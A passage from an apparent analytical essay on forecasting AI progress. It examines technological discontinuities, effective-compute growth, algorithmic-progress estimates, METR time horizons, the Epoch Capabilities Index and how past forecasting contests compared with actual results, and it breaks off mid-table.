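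Of the 38 trends, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years and 15 contained one of at least a hundred. Excluding jumps where the earlier trend was too unclear to extrapolate, 12 of the 38 trends (32%) had a jump of at least a hundred years. Nuclear weapons provided about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable provided more than 2,000 years in the speed of messages. Some famous breakthroughs produced no jump of even ten years on the measures chosen, including penicillin in deaths from syphilis and AlexNet in image recognition, although AlexNet could be compared with only two earlier years of competition results. Chess programs also made no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

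AI Impacts calls its figures a "loose upper bound" because it chose trends that looked likely to jump. A separate check, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found 12 big jumps among 50 technologies. It guesses that a third of them would survive closer study, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%, and says this might still be too high.

These counts give different base rates for AI depending on whether jumps are measured per year or per new record. The trends averaged about 0.001 clear, century-sized jumps a year, which suggests a 1% chance per decade for any one trend. But such jumps also made up 1.4% of new data points. If someone sets a new AI record twice a year, the chance of at least one jump among the decade's 20 records is about 25%. The rates differ because some of the trends run for centuries with few entries, and no one knows whether years or new records are the better unit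 for AI.

Measuring jumps in years also hides advances that would matter in a fast-moving field. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, ten years of progress brings 15 halvings, or about a 33,000-fold reduction. A discovery that cut the requirement a hundredfold at once would equal only about four and a half years of progress. That is too little for AI Impacts to count, but it could make an otherwise correct forecast of 2032 more than four years too late. The rarity of century-sized jumps is therefore weak evidence against surprises large enough to matter to AGI forecasters.

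Some inventions also changed the rate of progress. The number of books produced in western Europe doubled about every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a new material appeared in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A forecaster who treated such a change as a one-time jump would have underestimated progress by more each year.

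### Growth in effective compute

The estimate by Genewein and colleagues that effective compute grows about tenfold a year comes from multiplying three yearly rates:

1.5 (hardware) × 2.5 (spending) × 3 (algorithms) = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this figure down to be cautious. The first two factors, computing power per dollar and spending on hardware, together roughly account for the growth of the largest training runs. The algorithmic factor is how much less compute a developer needs each year to get the same result. If a training run that took 900 chips last year takes 300 this year, the developer can do three times as much with the same chips.

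The hardware factor has the longest record, about sixty years, but contributes least. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about 17% of the total growth, spending for 38% and algorithms for 45%. Nobody can count algorithmic progress directly, and estimates of it vary a lot. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), two OpenAI researchers rebuilt later image-recognition models and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a factor of only 1.7 a year. Genewein and colleagues also cite a recent estimate of about 6 for modern models. Replacing the algorithmic factor of 3 with 1.7 gives total yearly growth of 6.4, and replacing it with 6 gives 22.5. Over five years, the lower rate would multiply effective compute by about 10,000 and the higher one by nearly 6 million.

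Multiplying the three rates also assumes that each would stay the same if the others changed. That assumption is questionable for algorithms, because some may save more compute as training runs grow.

### Many small improvements or a few large ones

Ho and colleagues describe a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms from across computing, in which many stagnated while others improved enormously. For problems with a million items, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware. In a separate test, researchers ran modern programs for solving logic puzzles on computers from about 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on modern computers. Both combinations solved a similar number of puzzles, so two decades of better algorithms had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

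To measure the rate for language models, Ho and colleagues collected published results for more than 400 models and were able to use about 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. Each had a known size, amount of training data and error on one of three standard collections of text. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which a model's size and data count for more the later it was published:

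effective size = *N* × e^(*g* × (year − starting year))

with a similar term for data. If a model from 2020 makes fewer errors than one from 2016 with the same size and data, the formula treats it as though it were larger, and *g* measures by how much. They concluded that the compute needed for a given error had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months. That range is wider than it sounds. Over ten years, halving every eight months saves a factor of 33,000, while 14 months gives 380 and 5 months gives 17 million.

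The method can estimate an average rate but can't show that progress was steady, because the formula assumes a constant rate. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which better algorithms changed how fast error falls with scale. These accounted for 88–91% of the variation in held-out results, compared with 91% for the version they preferred. The data therefore give little basis for choosing between a steady stream of improvements and a few inventions that become more valuable as models grow.

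Estimates of this kind also depend on the level of performance chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated how quickly the compute needed for image recognition had fallen. It halved about every eight months for a model that gets 60% of images right, but in 20 days for one that gets 88% right, which was close to the best at the time. Later estimates for language models seem to agree more closely with each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. But the first is Ho and colleagues' figure for training, the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of running open models, so their agreement may be partly luck.

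In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the improvements behind the trend, which they put at a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same error. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but they overlapped, and the combined gain was only 7.9. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements the team had not tested brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

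The team's explanation is that some improvements pay off mainly at large scale. It compared transformers with *LSTMs*, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. At a fairly high error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a lower error, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much. Let the reducible part of the error fall as *C*^−*a* for the old design and *C*^−*b* for the new one, where *C* is compute. Then

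compute saved by the new design ∝ *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If *a*/*b* is 0.7, the saving doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. When developers quadruple their compute each year, this saving grows by about 50% a year without any new invention.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, which was well below that of the largest training runs. They estimate that, at that scale, replacing LSTMs with transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, and adopting the Chinchilla balance of model size and data reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. The other improvements they counted contributed a combined factor of 2.6. The total is a factor of about 3,360, or 11.7 doublings, of which the two large changes account for 10.4. The remaining factor of 6.5 between this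 total and the 22,000 might come from better data or from many small improvements they missed.

These estimates rest on a very long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 level is more than a million times the compute at which the fitted curves begin. A conference listing of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the total as 6,930, twice the figure in the revised paper. The two large changes account for close to 90% of the gain in both versions, and they still accounted for most of it when the team varied the difference between the two curves by 25%. But few people have tried to scale LSTMs well, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The team also thinks training data could matter a good deal, but ran no experiments on it.

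Genewein and colleagues attribute algorithmic progress largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. For pretraining up to 2023, the evidence now tends to favor a few breakthroughs. The experiments measured improvements individually, whereas the trend studies averaged over them. Neither type of study covers reinforcement learning or extended reasoning, which later changed the field, so the relative contributions of breakthroughs and incremental changes might be different since 2023.

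The effect on predictability is mixed. A few large inventions can still produce a smooth trend if the benefit of each one grows gradually with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a forecaster who compares each year's models with an old design could see the gap widen and wrongly assume that new ideas keep arriving. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, *mixture-of-experts* models, which switch on only part of the network for each token, appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold.

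If large ideas do drive the long-run trend, too few have occurred to estimate how often they come. Assuming they arrive at random at a constant average rate, two in eleven years is consistent with anything from one every 45 years to one every 18 months. This is the case discussed earlier, in which surprises are too few to average out.

Recognising such ideas may also take a lot of compute. Sutskever pointed out that the transformer's inventors used no more than 64 chips in any single experiment. However, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes work by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest advances had historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Both could be right about the transformer, since an idea can take little compute to try but look only modestly useful until someone trains a large model with it. In that case, a forecaster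 who watched small experiments would have seen the transformer but probably underrated it.

The same question affects who benefits. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers a scenario in which many developers can easily copy new algorithms. Rivals would soon match any company's breakthrough, and people with little money could soon train models that only the leaders can afford today. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest this would take longer than the headline rate implies. They estimate that algorithms had made very small training runs only about 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law would provide.

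### S-shaped curves

Many forecasters expect technologies to follow an S-shaped curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau. The simplest version is the *logistic curve*,

*Q* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* the growth rate and *t*₀ the moment when growth is half complete. Well before *t*₀ this is almost exactly an exponential curve, so a decade of steady doubling is what both an S-curve and endless growth would look like.

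Forecasters who estimate an S-curve's ceiling early tend to put it too low. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, simulated 10,000 logistic curves with random noise and fitted each one using only its early part. When only the first 5% of the rise was visible, the median estimate of the ceiling was about 40% of the true value, and the bias lasted until 30–40% of the rise was visible. The estimates of the growth rate were roughly right throughout. Wagenvoort suggests that this bias helps explain why forecasters have so often underestimated solar power and electric cars. It is also a reason to be suspicious of ceilings estimated by fitting an S-curve to AI's early growth.

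Better methods have produced encouraging results. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) studied 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their curves had very similar shapes. Forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even when made decades ahead from only the first 5% of the rise. But Wagenvoort acknowledges in the thesis that the sample includes only technologies that spread far enough. A forecaster who sees only the first 5% can't know whether a new technology will be one of them. The curves also measure how widely people use a technology, which has a natural limit, such as the number of households that might want a telephone. The ability of AI models has no such obvious limit to estimate.

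A plateau in one method does not necessarily stop the field. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that each technology levels off but its successor takes over, so that a "cascade of S-curves" adds up to exponential growth. The move from LSTMs to transformers fits this description, but the argument assumes that a successor will arrive each time, and two large changes in eleven years are weak evidence for that. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this reasoning back to the historian Henry Adams. In the 1900s, Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Growth in coal extraction was not evidence that thought would grow in the same way. Fisher and Severini conclude that disagreement about whether AI will transform society is mostly about how technological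 change works in general, rather than about AI itself. This seems fair for disputes over whether a successor will arrive, but how LSTMs scale is a technical question.

Spending on AI infrastructure, one of the inputs to AI progress, is almost certain to level off somewhat. The four largest spenders invest $300 billion a year. If that grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about $29 trillion in five years, roughly a quarter of current world output. Unless AI makes the economy far larger, spending growth has to slow well before then. If spending stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues' three factors imply that effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year (1.5 × 3) instead of 11.25-fold, and a thousandfold increase would take just under five years instead of about three. But if algorithmic gains come mostly from scale, they would shrink too. With *a*/*b* at 0.7 and compute growing only 1.5-fold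 a year, the algorithmic factor would fall to about 1.13 and total growth to 1.7-fold a year. The same thousandfold increase would then take about 13 years, unless researchers found another idea as good as the transformer.

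## Trends in the measured abilities of AI models

Forecasters could predict effective compute perfectly and still not know what a model trained with it could do. They therefore also track models' abilities, mostly on two scales that have no maximum score. METR's *time horizon* measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number. Both have risen fairly steadily for years and began to rise faster in 2024, around when developers started training models to reason at length.

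### Timing people to measure machines

METR first times software engineers on tasks such as writing a function or training a classifier, giving them written instructions and a program that checks the result. About four people usually attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian (2026). METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's human time, so one hour and four hours average to two. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure.

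AI models then attempt the same tasks, usually several times each. They succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is that chance expressed as odds. The constant α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how much its odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon the odds are even, so the right-hand side is zero and *t* = 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon the odds are four to one, which makes *t* shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). If β is 0.5, that factor is about 7, and a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of about 35 minutes. GPT-4's horizons are about 4 minutes at 50% and 37 seconds at 80%. The choice of success rate matters a great deal to someone deciding what work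 to give a model, but it matters less for the growth rate, because both horizons double together as long as β stays the same.

A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people. A model with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in minutes or work on it all day, and METR does not factor in the model's working time.

A model with a five-hour horizon at 50% success probably solves many five-hour tasks almost every time and fails many others almost every time, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if repeated attempts were independent, a model would pass all its attempts at a task or fail all of them in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%.

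METR does not use release dates to fit the curve. It adds them only when it plots the horizons, so the exponential growth on its chart comes from the data and not from the method. Nguyen and Fithian criticise other aspects of the chart but do not dispute that growth.

### From seven months to 3.6

In METR's original dataset, released in March 2025, the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) also put the historical doubling time at about seven months (210 days), but found that it had shortened to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

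METR has since changed its tasks twice. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased their number from 170 to 228 and acknowledged that the trend is "somewhat sensitive" to which tasks are included. The second change came in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are more open-ended and, by METR's estimates, take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

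| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, to August | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The rows come from different sets of tasks, and two of them cover a year or less, so they are only roughly comparable. (Both news reports give four months as the doubling time in the original chart. That would make the recent speed-up look very small, but METR's own figure was seven.)

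The choice between these rates affects forecasts much more than the choice of starting point. In late 2025 the best model had a horizon of about five hours. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach about 54 hours in two years, or a little over one working week. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 508 hours in the same period, or roughly three months of full-time work. Reaching around 2,000 hours, a working year for a person, would take five years at the slower rate and about two years and seven months at the faster one.

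So far, the faster rate has been more accurate. GPT-6 Astra came out about ten months after Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the five-hour horizon. Seven-month doublings would have raised the horizon to between 13 and 14 hours by then, and 3.6-month doublings to about 34 hours, which is much closer to a working week. The 3.6-month figure is partly based on the same models, so this comparison tests the old rate more than it confirms the new one.

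The doubling time also changes little when people analyse the data differently. Kinniment and colleagues included robustness checks in the update, and nine days later an outsider, ErnestScribbler (2026), published another, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, even when it is based on a handful of people or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A change of that size would keep a doubling time of 3.6 months between about 3.2 and 4 months.

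The horizons were much less stable than the doubling time. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual engineers, would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. A five-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about two hours to eleven and a half. Such an error would not change the doubling time, because multiplying every human time by the same amount shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

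An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. If METR's strongest engineers worked on its hardest tasks, their times would be shorter than an average engineer's. METR would then underestimate the horizons of recent models relative to those of older ones, and true growth would be faster than its estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

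### One scale for many benchmarks

Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software. ECI draws on a wider range of tests. It exists because individual benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once scores get close to the maximum, which Epoch AI estimates typically happens within one to three years. Benchmarks also can't distinguish between the weakest models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%.

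Their solution is to estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* the benchmark's difficulty and *a* how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. No model has to take every test, because models that took two benchmarks show how the difficulty of one compares with that of the other. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

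Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and another 165, and *a* is 0.1 for both. Three models with abilities of 130, 150 and 170 would be expected to score 27%, 73% and 95% on the easier benchmark, and 3%, 18% and 62% on the harder one. Progress would appear to slow down on the easier benchmark and speed up on the harder one, even though ability rises by 20 points on the index from each model to the next.

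ECI's roughly straight-line rise and the exponential growth of METR's horizon are much the same finding in different units. Both methods use the same kind of curve, in which each equal step in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. METR converts ability into hours, so each step also multiplies the hours by a fixed factor. ECI's units have no everyday meaning, which Nguyen and Fithian see as a tradeoff for combining so many tests. The formula also doesn't guarantee that ten points near the top of the scale are worth as much to a scientist or an employer as ten points lower down.

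### A broken trend or a steeper one

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to April 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 points a year afterward. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up less, by 40%, in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and developers were also putting much more effort into reinforcement learning.

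This is the best recent test of whether trends continue when the method changes, and people draw opposite conclusions from it. Some think the new method broke the trend, so no one could have predicted today's abilities from pre-2024 data. Others think progress continued along a smooth line that became steeper.

Supporters of the first view can point to the slower progress of models without the new training. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If a general cause such as growth in computing power were responsible, non-reasoning models would probably have sped up too. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because developers had less reason to keep improving non-reasoning models while they were replacing them.

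Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested more carefully whether progress has sped up. It used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index made from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. For each, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results and checked how well they predicted the next six months, then repeated this with more of the data each time. On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

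WeirdML was the exception, showing no speed-up. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on that kind of work. The three measures that did speed up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Because progress sped up only where reinforcement learning should help, this pattern is fairly good evidence that the method caused the speed-up. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so its results could fail to show a modest change.

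The same analysis also offers some support for a smooth line. Several unbroken, steadily accelerating curves predicted each individual measure about as well as the two straight lines did, so Epoch AI can't say exactly how fast progress is growing. It also notes that "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that arrived within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning, more computing while the model runs, and models that write out their reasoning. If the change was a bundle of smaller ones, one would expect a gradual bend.

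The dates also fit a gradual acceleration slightly better. ECI's estimated turning point in April 2024 came five months before the first public reasoning model. That gap may not mean much. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* cautions that the method estimates a single turning point, while real accelerations might be more continuous. Individual scores are also imprecise. The 90% range for o1-mini is 133 to 138, about four months of progress at the new rate.

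Greenblatt's evidence is that there were no very large jumps in 2025. He had seen reasonable arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning would produce very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. Developers did scale it up, and they also trained several models much larger than GPT-4. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate.

Both sides seem to be partly right. The new methods probably caused the speed-up, and nobody could have predicted it from the earlier measurements. But the trend became steeper with at most a moderate jump, so the error in an older forecast would have grown gradually. Someone who extended the ECI trend in April 2024 at 8 points a year would have predicted a gain of 16 points over the next two years, when the real gain was about 30. They would have expected that level of ability in January 2028, 21 months too late. That is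 a serious error for anyone making plans, but it is smaller than the gaps between many published dates for AGI.

It is also unclear which slope to use now. Reinforcement learning started from a small share of training compute, so developers could increase it much faster than total compute. If its share grew from 1% to 50% in two years, while total compute grew fourfold each year, its compute would have grown 800-fold. Over the next two years it could grow at most 32-fold, even if it used all training compute. Forecasters who think reinforcement learning broke the trend therefore have reason to expect slower progress once its share can no longer rise quickly, unless another method takes over, while those who see one smooth, accelerating curve have reason to expect even shorter doubling times. The measurements up to 2026 do not clearly support either view.

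### When longer tasks are not harder

METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In their reanalysis of METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficulty rises with human time without this assumption. They found that it rises by a nearly constant amount per doubling for most task lengths, but barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

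Their version better predicted models' successes on tasks held back from the fitting, by all twelve accuracy scores they used. Most of the improvement came from models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% range.

Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results suggests that the speed-up after 2024 was real, rather than an illusion caused by models crossing this easy stretch. They gave each model an ability score based on which tasks it solved, without converting the score into minutes. After rescaling, these scores were nearly identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the improved horizons were. METR seems to have measured the models' software ability quite well but attached slightly misleading times to it. The trend in that ability, including the faster recent growth, doesn't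 depend on the conversion to minutes.

Future growth in the time horizon of AI models might depend on how much harder tasks become for them as the tasks get longer. The tasks in this study take up to about 30 hours, and no one knows how quickly difficulty rises beyond that. If month-long tasks are barely harder than week-long ones, a small improvement would take a model from one to the other and more than quadruple its horizon. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could appear stuck while models kept getting better. Either way, the doubling time would change even though the models were improving at the same rate.

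In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a reason to expect difficulty to level off as tasks get longer. Cotra observes that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project that takes years of labour nearly always consists of smaller ones. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a manager agent might split a huge project into tasks of that size and hand them out, so that agents could make progress on projects of any length.

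Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely. Human teams work better when everyone has some sense of the whole project, and dividing a six-month project into parts that don't require it might itself take two months. But agents are cheap to run and can do tedious work at length, so they can keep far more detailed records than people do. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need, since one person's working time may be a poor measure for very large tasks.

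### Running out of long tasks

A model's time horizon is hard to estimate once the model passes most of the tasks. To find the point where success falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks on both sides of it, and long tasks are expensive to create and to time. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The larger task set did narrow the range for Claude Opus 4.5, whose upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

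Cotra gives the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or about two years of progress at seven months per doubling. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, so very few remained to show where its limit was. By March 2026, Cotra considered even the enlarged task set nearly saturated.

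The November update extended the range with longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long most of them would take people. The newest points on the chart therefore depend on how well experts can judge work that few people have done under test conditions. If experts consistently overestimate long tasks, the horizon will seem to grow faster than it does. ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time barely changes is reassuring about random errors, but less so about systematic errors like this one.

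These ranges matter more for the latest model than for the long-run trend. Growth from a few seconds to many hours over seven years leaves no doubt that models' software ability has risen enormously. But the ranges obscure the most recent change in the growth rate, and forecasts are most sensitive to that change.

### Work that no program can check

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that the tasks behind METR's chart cover only programming and AI research, although many people have used the chart as evidence that AGI is close. A rising horizon supports that conclusion only if the measure tracks general ability (claim 4).

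There is some evidence that a single scale can describe the abilities of AI models. On METR's software tasks, one ability score for each model and the time each task takes a human predict success well. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks from different developers and subjects, and its growth sped up in the same year as that of METR's time horizon. If each test measured an unrelated skill, a single scale would fit them poorly. However, companies train their models on many of these subjects at once, so scores could rise together without the models improving much at work they aren't trained for.

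The time a task takes humans is also a weaker predictor of AI success outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found only a low correlation between the two in video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found human completion time a poor predictor across a broad range of paid work. A time horizon would mean little in such fields, even if the models were improving quickly.

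Even within software, tests that use tidy tasks may overstate the models' abilities. METR rated its original tasks for "messiness", its term for features that make real work harder than a test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the results on the messier half should have been METR's headline finding, because no model succeeded on more than 30% of those tasks. However, those were early models, and a low success rate can still be rising quickly.

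In its November update, METR directly tested models on work that needs judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

The results do show signs of progress. Newsroom America reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". But there are few such tasks, and METR has no scale for them on which a doubling would be meaningful, so the change in verbal ratings could reflect fast or slow progress. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

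Company data suggest a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that time horizons estimated from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work.

Claim 3, that scores on a given measure follow a steady trend, has good support for checkable work in software and mathematics, though the slope changed in 2024. Claim 4 has much weaker support. These results are consistent with Lambert's position, that engineering ability can rise rapidly without general superintelligence following, and with the more optimistic view that judgment is improving too but started from further behind. Designing a good evaluation takes judgment and is part of AI research, so judgment also matters for Kokotajlo's forecast, which depends on AI taking over that research. To extend METR's trend line to that point, a forecaster has to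 assume a rate of improvement in judgment that nobody has yet been able to measure.

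## Forecasts checked against what happened

Nobody can yet check a forecast of when AGI will arrive. But since 2021 several groups have collected AI forecasts with nearer dates, and many of those dates have passed. Forecasters mostly underestimated what AI models would be able to do. Some may have been too timid to extend a trend they could already see, in which case simply extending it would have been more accurate. In other cases progress may have sped up after they made their forecasts, so extending the earlier trend would also have underestimated it.

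### Two early contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, gave the first results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
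|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (academic and professional exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The results for MATH and MMLU were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in 2025, and even that had struck Steinhardt as surprisingly fast. They were a little unlucky, since the 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The 50.3% result, from 2022, was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for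 2026.

Plain extrapolation would probably have done even worse on MATH. The best score was 6.9% when the contest began, and the test's creators had found that scores rose very slowly as models grew. Then Google trained a language model called Minerva on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, and the record jumped to 50.3%.

Steinhardt registered forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with other people's. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither surprised him much. He ranked the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, about level with himself, and placed Hypermind's forecasters last. Their median of 72.5% for MMLU was too cautious, because public evidence already pointed to a higher score. Steinhardt had estimated that simply combining two existing models would give 74.2%.

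Steinhardt had also listed where he expected the improvement on MATH to come from. Most of those sources did contribute, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. An expert could therefore foresee many of the improvements over a single year, as well as their rough total.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) covered a wider range of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it for four months in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

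| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. So their low forecasts for AI did not come from general pessimism about technology.

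Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either. FRI explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such algorithms. The result is therefore some evidence for trend extrapolation in general, but not evidence that it would have predicted the Olympiad medal.

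XPT participants also forecast AGI, and their answers depended heavily on the wording. Hadshar and FRI report that superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. That survey defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transforms the world as deeply.

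### Forecasting one year ahead

People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict several numbers for the end of the year, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The starting scores for three of the benchmarks include those of OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024.

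| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
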